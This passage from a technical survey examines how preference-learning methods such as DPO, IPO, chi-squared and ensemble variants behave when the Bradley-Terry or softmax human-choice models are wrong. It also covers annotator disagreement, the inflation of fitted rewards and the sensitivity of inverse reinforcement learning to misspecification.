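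A deterministic label therefore produces a finite log-ratio, and a stronger penalty makes it smaller. If the first response wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the best fit is $h=(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. The table applies this formula to the response with a reference probability of 1%, using a penalty weight of 0.1 for both methods.

| Preference for the rare response | Its probability under DPO or RLHF | Its probability under IPO |
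|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 73% | 99.6% | 9.2% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

In their main experiment, Azar and colleagues recorded one comparison of each pair of actions in a three-action bandit. Action a beat b and c, and b beat c. They trained softmax policies for 18,000 steps from a uniform reference, repeating each run ten times. DPO gave action a all the probability at every penalty weight they tried. IPO stayed closer to uniform as the penalty grew. Solving its least-squares problem for $\tau=1$ gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

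Two further results in the paper don't follow from the data as printed. The first is that DPO removes an action that never wins. This is right if the action has lost at least once, but the printed data set contains only two contradictory comparisons of a and b, so nothing in it would lead DPO to remove c. The second is that, with four actions and mixed preferences, DPO reportedly favours action 1 and IPO favours action 4. If all pairs come up equally often, BTL ranks actions by average win rate, where action 4 leads by 69% to 50%, so DPO should favour action 4 too. Neither discrepancy affects the three-action experiment or the argument about deterministic labels.

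### What IPO does not fix

IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that annotators compared. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the IPO loss unchanged, as it does the DPO loss. Suppose the data contain a comparison of two responses but never a third. A policy could give the third response 98% and divide the remaining 2% between the other two in the ratio that minimises the IPO loss. The loss does not prevent this, although the KL penalty that motivated it would. Jiang and colleagues propose a separate term that rewards high probability on the responses used to train the reference policy.

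IPO can also get the order wrong. It drops BTL but still ranks responses by average win rate when the comparisons are drawn as its derivation assumes, so it puts B above A in the example with A, B and C. When comparisons are uneven, it can misrank responses even if the annotator is perfectly consistent. Like label smoothing, IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so it fails in the same way on the earlier four-arm example, in which a greedy evaluator rarely compares the two best arms. In the least-squares solution, arm 3 ranks above arm 4, the best arm, once each frequent pair is compared more than three times as often as the rare pair.

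Finally, IPO's target after one comparison is the same as after a thousand unanimous ones, as with label smoothing.

### When does a separate reward model help?

DPO and two-stage RLHF can give different results when the models are too small to represent the right answer. Each method then fits the closest reward it can represent. In two-stage RLHF, that reward is one the reward model's network can express, whereas in DPO it is one implied by a policy that the policy network can express.

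*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | The policy class contains the best policy | The policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward class contains the true reward** | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| **The reward class does not** | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

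The earlier three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, where uneven comparisons put response 1 above response 2, belongs in the top right. DPO's policy in this example earns a lower average true reward than the untrained policy. RLHF would avoid this if its reward model learned the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so at the starting point, $\theta=0$, the average true reward changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $(2-3)/3$. The second stage of RLHF would therefore make $\theta$ negative and favour response 2. The first stage only fits rewards to the comparisons, so the policy's limitations don't matter until the second stage, when the reward to maximise is already fixed.

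Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data, and penalises adjustments that would change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy. These adjustments account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

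Language models may often be in the situation that favours RLHF. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shi and colleagues show that the best next token depends on the rewards of all the answers that could follow and on how likely the reference policy is to write them. This function is more complicated than the reward and takes more data to learn, even when the policy can represent it. They construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect one part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. A reward estimator that is practical to compute has a slower guaranteed rate, proportional to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

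Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter language model, with another model supplying the true rewards. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward model, RLHF beat an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. When they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the whole policy trainable, DPO did better.

All of these comparisons assume that annotators follow BTL, so the only misspecification is in the reward class or the policy class. They don't show that a separate reward model protects against a wrong choice model. Azar and colleagues prove that a separate reward model makes no difference if both classes are unrestricted and the BTL fit is finite.

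### Chi-squared regularisation

A different response is to strengthen the penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study over-optimisation, in which a policy's true reward falls while its fitted reward keeps rising. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak where data are scarce, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average of the ratio itself. This requires a small change to DPO's loss, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio for a response.

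If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. With the mixed penalty, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. In the two-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the rare response's probability is 3.7% when annotators prefer it 60% of the time, 8.7% when they prefer it 73% of the time and 27% at 95%. An infinite fitted reward difference still raises its probability to 100%, so the mixed penalty alone does not solve the problem of deterministic labels. The published algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, also clips the implied reward difference at $2R$, so with $R=1$, gradient training on unanimous labels would stop when the rare response's probability reached about 18%.

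Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. A safe response has reward 0.5 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The fourth response is common and has reward 0. For $n=100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then assign the good one's reward to the bad one. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at $\beta=0.1$ chooses the bad response 60% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.20. The chi-squared version chooses it 3% of the time and gets 0.47, close to the 0.5 it would get by always choosing the safe response.

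The chi-squared theorem generalises this. How far the learned policy falls short of any given policy in true reward depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas DPO's guarantee requires good coverage of every policy in its class. The theorem assumes that annotators follow BTL, that rewards are bounded, that the policy class contains the optimum and that the responses came from the reference policy.

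### Over-optimisation in 2026

Engineers often break the last of those assumptions by training on responses written by other companies' models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove the assumption by using an ensemble. Their method splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a cautious DPO policy on each. After adjusting for differences in scale, it scores each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it. A response that looks good in only one part of the data therefore gets a low probability.

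They tested the method on a public data set whose responses came from many models. With DPO, the trained model's win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. With a large enough ensemble, the win rate rose and then levelled off. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ensemble method's best win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for chi-squared preference optimisation. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Barla and colleagues consider losses with a finite target, such as IPO's, sometimes effective, but say there is no proof that they prevent over-optimisation.

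Their own proof assumes BTL, bounded rewards, and finite sets of prompts and responses. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which bases its caution on a separate calibration data set, also uses the BTL likelihood or its extension to rankings.

An ensemble can detect errors on which its members disagree, such as a lucky win that falls into one part of the data, but not errors that all of them share. With plenty of comparisons of A, B and C, every part of the data contains nearly the same percentages, so every policy favours B. The members also agree when the evaluator is greedy, because the labels are unanimous in every part.

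Huang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can explain, where the aim is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. They prove that in this setting no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover a single good policy. A version of their method that repeatedly plays against itself does have a guarantee, but only with data that cover more than one policy.

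## Do real demonstrators and annotators depart from the assumed models?

Experimenters have measured people departing from both the softmax and BTL models. Most of these experiments are small, and the data closest to chatbot training show more about how annotators disagree with each other than about how any one of them chooses.

### Near-duplicate options

Under softmax, adding a copy of one option takes probability from all the others. If two equally good roads lead home and a near-copy of the second opens, the predicted share of the first falls from one half to one third. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction on 80 people recruited online. One group saw a grid with two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% of them took the left one. A second group saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right.

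From the first group's choices, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. The model that Bobu and colleagues propose predicts 47.5%. It divides each path's weight by its total similarity to the available paths:

$$P(i)\propto\frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j s(i,j)},$$

where $s(i,j)$ measures how alike paths $i$ and $j$ are. The second group had only 37 people, so the 95% margin of error runs from about 25% to 56%. That excludes the softmax prediction only narrowly.

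Fitting softmax to the second group's choices would give a misleading reward. If the people who went right split evenly among the three paths, the left path's fitted reward would be 0.73 higher than each right path's. The first group's choices imply that it is 0.10 lower.

Demonstrators may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case in theory but does not measure it.

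### Judging by regret

The usual model for comparing video clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the second includes a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

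They propose that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total future reward under the best policy. The probability of preferring a clip is still a logistic function, now of the difference in regret.

To test the idea, they taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 50 people and 1,812 preferences between short clips. On test data, the total-reward model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of 54% and the regret model 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss (average losses of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.69). The regret model predicts better, but neither model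 predicts individual answers well, partly because people could answer "same", and no model's loss can be below 0.69 on those answers.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm treats regret-based preferences as if they reflected total reward. With clips of equal length and a flexible reward, the algorithm learns a reward for each action equal to its advantage plus an arbitrary constant. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in that state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for all others. If the constant is zero, the best policy therefore stays best. But if a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, a large enough positive constant rewards the agent for avoiding the goal indefinitely.

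The two preference models agree on complete chatbot answers to the same prompt, because both answers start in the same state and run to the end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of tuning language models follows from either preference model. It also explores the opposite remedy, influencing people to choose as the model assumes.

The difference also matters when annotators judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by how they expect it to continue. The paper reports gains on mathematics and preference benchmarks from a regret-based training method, but these are only indirect evidence about how annotators judge.

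### Is the logistic curve the right shape?

In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) estimates the link function instead of assuming it. The method fits BTL, replaces the logistic curve with the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates, and repeats. The new curve can reach 0 or 1, so it can describe a greedy evaluator.

Yamasaki compared the two models on recent seasons of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. The flexible model usually ranked held-out pairs better. It also predicted win rates better, over a wide range of training sizes in tennis but only with little training data in football and baseball.

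Simulations in the same paper suggest that gains with little data come from reducing BTL's overfitting, not from correcting a wrong link. The tennis gains may reflect a wrong link, though Yamasaki says this is hard to verify. Only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players had met, so overfitting is plausible there too. Evidence from sport also applies only loosely to preferences.

A flexible link would not fit the earlier example, in which annotators prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. If A's reward is above B's, it exceeds C's reward by more than B's does, so under any non-decreasing link annotators would choose A over C at least as often as B over C.

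### Cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Three annotators with different rankings are enough to create a cycle. If each annotator ranked three responses at random, a cycle would appear in one case out of 18.

Language models, which can serve as annotators, also produce preference cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models choose between every pair of items in four data sets on topics such as jokes and city populations. A mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking.

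Even if BTL is right, noisy choices sometimes form cycles by chance. To allow for this, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models' film preferences, compares the share of cycles in the data with the share in choices simulated from the fitted BTL model, using the same pairs and the same number of comparisons. A higher share in the data than in the simulations is evidence against BTL.

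*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a language-model exam, but the "voters" were metrics such as accuracy and running time. A subject counted if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles.

### Disagreement between annotators

The best evidence from chatbot data is about disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines two public data sets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

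In a sample the researchers examined by hand, different preferences for answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste, whereas standard reward modelling treats it as noise.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't by itself contradict BTL, which predicts it whenever two rewards are close. But if each person has stable tastes, individuals may choose almost deterministically even though the group is divided, and the group's preference rates may not fit BTL. We can't tell from the data how consistent individuals are, because the votes on each pair come from different people. Disagreement helps keep the fitted rewards finite if the training data include every vote.

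### How labelling makes people look more certain

Developers often discard that disagreement before training. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice. The original releases of both data sets included only the combined labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

If annotators vote independently and each prefers A to B with probability 75%, the fitted reward difference depends on which labels the developer keeps.

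| Labels used for training | Share favouring A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 75% | 1.10 |
| Majority of three votes | 84% | 1.69 |
| Majority of five votes | 90% | 2.16 |
| Only cases where three votes agree | 96% | 3.30 |
| The more likely answer every time | 100% | infinite |

Keeping only unanimous groups of three exactly triples the fitted difference, because it cubes the odds.

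Dropping ties also inflates the fitted difference between two answers. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% see no difference. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, as in Knox and colleagues' study, A gets 60% of the vote and the fitted difference is 0.41. Without the ties, A gets 75% and the fitted difference is 1.10.

Collecting one label per pair doesn't distort the preference rate. If annotators prefer one kind of response 75% of the time, one vote on each of many similar pairs still averages 75%. But a reward model flexible enough to treat every pair separately fits each label as if it were a unanimous preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes it as typical for each response to appear in only one comparison, in contrast to a public chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons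 of 130 models.

The last row of the table describes an AI judge that always gives its more likely answer. Language models do roughly this at temperature 0, which selects the most probable next token at each step. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* checks this directly by presenting the same pair to a model ten times at temperature 0. If the answer never changes, repeating the question adds no information. A developer who can read the judge's probabilities could train on a probability of 75% instead of rounding it up to 100%.

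Zhang and colleagues trained BTL reward models, some on majority labels and others on all the votes, to measure the effect of majority voting. For MultiPref pairs on which annotators largely agreed, the average predicted probability that the model's favoured answer would win was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all votes. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.

The MultiPref probabilities correspond to reward differences of about 1.3 and 0.7. In the earlier two-response example, with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a difference of 1.3 raises the rare response's probability from 1% to 99.98%, and a difference of 0.7 raises it to 92%.

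### Do trained reward models inflate?

These probabilities also support the opposing view, that rewards stay moderate in practice. Even with majority labels, the average prediction was far from certain. A widely used 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 84% on the MultiPref pairs with high annotator agreement.

However, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the same model gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 76%. This suggests overconfidence, but the measure exaggerates it, because always taking the higher of the two probabilities means that random errors alone would push the average above 50%.

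The growing gap that Hong and colleagues measured between chosen and rejected answers is more direct evidence, and it appeared within a single pass through the data. Successful training also widens the gap somewhat, so a wider gap alone doesn't show harm. But when they trained a chatbot on the BTL reward, that reward kept rising while the score from a separate model standing in for human judgement levelled off in the second half of training. With their penalty on the average reward, that score kept rising.

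On a public test of reward models, the penalty's strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 70.1% without the penalty and 70.0% with it.

A test loss that rises after the first pass through the training data is weaker evidence of misspecification, because this also happened in the Iterative Data Smoothing experiments, where the labels followed BTL. For DPO and similar methods, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes over-optimisation to a lack of normalisation in the implied reward. It also lists rival explanations, such as the preferred and rejected answers being too similar.

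Sun and colleagues explain why sharing parameters can keep rewards finite. A reward model computes its score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and the answer. If similar answers win some comparisons and lose others, their labels pull the reward in opposite directions, as repeated noisy comparisons of one pair would. Sun and colleagues also prove that, if BTL holds, a suitable neural network's predicted preference rates approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

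Their bound on the reward error becomes weak when preference rates are close to 0 or 100%, so they recommend comparing answers with similar rewards. This conflicts with another proposal of theirs, to compare answers to different prompts. They favour such comparisons because the rewards tend to be further apart, which makes labels more accurate. But a larger difference in reward also moves preference rates closer to 0 or 100%.

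### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference probabilities. If the fitted reward ranks all answers correctly, the highest-scoring one is the best, whatever the spacing between scores. They assume annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the true rewards differ more. Under that assumption, the ranking that agrees most often with the labels is the true one, even if BTL is wrong.

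They prove that a model's ranking is mostly correct if it agrees with annotators often enough. But the theorem requires agreement above 85%, and the most accurate annotators in their numerical examples label only 84.3% of pairs correctly. No ranking can agree with those labels more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply to any of the examples.

BTL training maximises likelihood rather than agreement, so in the earlier three-arm example with a greedy evaluator, the bounded fit got every rare comparison wrong because this let it fit the common ones better. The example with A, B and C violates the annotator assumption itself, because annotators find the large difference between A and C harder to judge than the small one between B and C.

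Instead of fitting BTL, Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost, without reference to its opponent, and use the log-odds as the reward. They report good results in experiments with six language models, two data sets and six levels of annotation noise. In a bandit with separate rewards, this method would rank the greedy evaluator's three arms correctly, because the best arm never loses. For the same reason, it would rank an arm first if that arm's only comparison was a lucky win.

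*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) gives evidence that the order of the fitted scores can change in practice. It fits BTL scores to comparisons between possible outcomes of an event. When the compared outcomes came mostly from the language model's own predictions, the scores ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

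Sun and colleagues make their claim for settings where only the ranking of answers matters, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In RLHF with a KL penalty, two reward models that rank answers the same way can still produce very different chatbots.

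## How large can the reward error be when the human model is slightly wrong?

No formula for human choice is exactly right, so reward learning is useful only if small errors in the formula cause tolerable errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this. They measure model error as the KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed policy for the same reward, and reward error as the squared distance between the true reward parameters $\theta^*$ and the estimate $\hat\theta$.

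### A person designed to mislead

The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any data set and any limit on the model error, however small, there is a person who stays within that limit for every reward, whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the data, and whose reward the MLE gets badly wrong. The theorem's lower bound on the squared error is half the largest squared distance between any two permitted parameters. Half is too high, because if parameters run from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25. The construction does guarantee an error of a quarter of the largest squared distance.

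In a slight variant of their example, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so she prefers large numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and small ones if it is near 0. She picks once and chooses 0.99. Under the softmax model, the estimate $\hat\theta$ is close to 1.

But suppose this person follows softmax with one exception. When $\theta$ is below 0.001, she gives a billion times the usual weight to a narrow band of numbers around 0.99. If the band is $10^{-12}$ wide, she picks a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the model error is about 0.012. A narrower band would make the model error even smaller. Yet her one observed choice is hundreds of millions of times more probable if $\theta$ is near 0 than if it is near 1. The true parameter is near 0, so the estimate is off by almost the whole range.

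Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice. It fixes the data first and then invents a person who departs from the assumed choice model exactly at the observed action. If she kept choosing numbers, almost all of them would fall outside the band, and the estimate would move close to the truth. More data therefore corrects this error, unlike the errors in the earlier sections.

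### A bound that depends on curvature

The encouraging theorem averages over the data sets that a person would actually produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{model error}.$$

Here the model error is measured only at the true reward and averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving this error halves the bound.

The number $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It means that the log-likelihood of an action, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$, so the curve has a single peak and no flat stretches.

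With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood under the assumed model peaks at $\hat\theta$, so moving from there to $\theta^*$ lowers it by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. This drop equals the divergence at $\theta^*$ minus the divergence at $\hat\theta$, which is at most the model error. Therefore $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ is at most $2/c$ times the model error, which gives the bound.

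Hong and colleagues illustrate the assumption with someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Raising the reward of chocolate should never make that person switch to vanilla. They also give a navigation problem where the assumption fails. From the centre of a three-by-three grid, going up has value $\max(\theta, 10-\theta)$. If the alternative is worth 6, going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, and a softmax agent goes up 98% of the time at $\theta=0$, 27% at $\theta=5$ and 98% at $\theta=10$. The likelihood of going up therefore has two peaks at opposite ends of the range, and a tiny error in the model can change which peak is higher.

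### Where the likelihood goes flat

Even the plain two-arm softmax model satisfies the assumption only if the rewards are bounded, because the curvature of $\log\sigma(d)$ shrinks as the reward difference $d$ grows. The curvature is $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, which is largest when the arms tie and falls roughly like $e^{-d}$ for large $d$.

| Largest reward difference allowed | $c$ | Multiplier $2/c$ |
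|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 44,000 |
| no limit | 0 | infinite |

A small model error really can cause a large reward error, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a person values two arms 6.91 apart. Softmax predicts that she picks the better one 99.9% of the time, but she actually picks it 99.99% of the time. The model error is 0.0007, and the fitted difference is 9.21, which is 2.3 too high. Near a tie, the same model error would shift the fitted difference by only 0.07. If she always picked the better arm, the model error would be only 0.001, but the fitted difference would be infinite.

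*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes a related problem in RLHF, where a model uses some comparisons to predict others, and a small change in the first can greatly change the predictions. If A and B each beat C 99.9% of the time, BTL predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If A's rate against C rises to 99.99%, the predicted rate for A over B rises to 91%. The paper proves that models of rankings of three or more options are less sensitive in this sense than BTL.

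Read literally, the assumption is also too strict for most MDPs, because it requires curvature in every state. In a state where the agent's actions can't affect the reward, its choices are the same for every $\theta$, so the curvature is zero. The argument above needs curvature only on average over the visited states.

### Simulated biases and real pilots

Hong and colleagues then tested how the two errors are related. Their first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 cells. An agent that reaches the goal earns 3 per step for the rest of the episode. It earns 1 per step if it stops at a nearer waypoint instead, and 0 if it falls into lava. Each move has a 30% chance of missing its intended cell. The learner is given everything except the goal's reward, which it estimates by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4.

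The simulated demonstrators had one of two biases. Some underestimated how often moves go astray, so they took risky paths to the goal. Others were short-sighted, with a discount factor below the correct 0.98, and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew gradually with the model error.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the model error that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is far too loose to explain this result. For five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a demonstrator whose discount factor is 0.97 instead of 0.98, the bound is 500. The squared reward error in these grids can't exceed 9, so the theorem gives a useful limit here only if $c$ is above about 110.

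The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated each test on ten data sets of 10,000 observations each. Some demonstrators misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished training. The reward error again rose gradually with the model error.

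Finally, ten people played a simplified version. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error shrank as the share of the human policy grew.

These results support the claim that better human models give better rewards, but the tests were easy in two ways. The learner had to estimate only one number, within a narrow range, so it had few ways to go wrong. And mixing in the true policy improves a model in every respect, while a real improvement might correct one bias and leave others in place. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues also found that reward errors shrink as behavioural models improve, and that wrong models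 can cause large errors.

### Which wrong models can a learner tolerate?

Skalse and Abate work out which kinds of people a learner can be wrong about without harm, rather than bounding the error for a given person. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Let $g$ be the rule that the person follows and $f$ the rule that the learner assumes. The learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$.

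In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and that $f$ would identify the optimal policies if it were correct. A stricter version requires $\hat R$ to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

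The optimality model assumes that a person takes all the best actions and no others. It tolerates no misspecification because, under the model, every pattern of behaviour determines exactly which actions are best. If someone picks arm A 75% of the time and arm B 25%, the model implies that the arms are equally good. If a person's behaviour under some reward differs from what the model predicts, it therefore matches the prediction for a reward with different optimal policies.

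The softmax model, applied to the values $Q(s,a)$ of optimal behaviour, tolerates much more misspecification. As in the earlier bandit case, it assigns the highest value to the most common action, so the inferred optimal policies are right for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

Under the stricter version, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong noise scale, which stretches or shrinks all the rewards together. The fit to the driver who picks at random among slower routes fails this version because it puts the fastest route first but ties all the others.

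The maximum-entropy version of softmax, which maximum-likelihood IRL usually assumes, is less tolerant of errors in the human model than the first version. It adds a bonus for future randomness, so a person who follows it may most often choose a worse action that leaves more options open. The learner has to correct for this bonus, and the correction can introduce an error if the person doesn't value randomness in that way.

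### A small error in the discount factor

These definitions treat any difference in optimal policies as a failure, however slight. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that when the learner's discount factor is only slightly wrong, the inferred policies are not guaranteed to be similar to the right ones. The first paper had left this question open but supposed that they would be similar.

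A distance called STARC measures the error between two rewards. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way are at distance 0, two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and unrelated rewards are at about 0.5. The worst-case loss, as a share of the largest possible loss, is small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

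When the human model uses the wrong discount factor, the reward error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, even if the assumed and true discount factors are almost equal. An environment from the paper shows why. An agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. For example, the direct route could give a reward of 1, while the other route gives −27 now and 30 one step later.

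- With a discount factor of 0.90, the investment is worth $-27+0.90\times30=0$, so the direct route is better.
- With a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth $-27+0.95\times30=1.5$, so the investment is better.

A short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.90 chooses the direct route 73% of the time under softmax. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.95 concludes that the investment is worth 1 less than the direct route, when it is actually worth 0.5 more at that factor. The inferred reward ranks the only two routes in the wrong order, so the STARC distance is 1.

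The analyst can't detect this error from the demonstrations, because a person for whom the second route has zero reward would behave in exactly the same way. The inference would be correct for that person.

A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect only if the hidden rewards are larger. For example, if the person uses 0.949 instead of 0.95, an investment that costs 1,423.5 and returns 1,500 is large enough. If no reward can exceed 3 in size, however, an error of 0.05 changes the value of the second route by at most 0.15, which is too little to overturn a lead of 1.

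The same paper proves a matching result for errors about how the environment works, using a grid where moves may slip diagonally. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 if a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, up-right or down-right, but if steps never slip, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1. A learner that is wrong about the slipping may therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

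A third result covers small changes in behaviour of any kind. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, softmax included, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 under such changes, however small they are. Suppose a person values two arms 0.02 apart, so that softmax predicts she picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If a slight distraction reduces this to 49.5%, the fitted reward ranks the worse arm higher.

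Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because a small distraction can reverse the ranking of arms worth 5.01 and 4.99 just as easily. Requiring a minimum difference between the arms would help. If their rewards always differed by at least 1, she would pick the better arm at least 73% of the time, and no small distraction could reverse the ranking.

### Options the person never considered

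A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

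Under maximum likelihood, repeated purchases would make the flashy pack's fitted lead grow without limit, although the shopper never compared the two.

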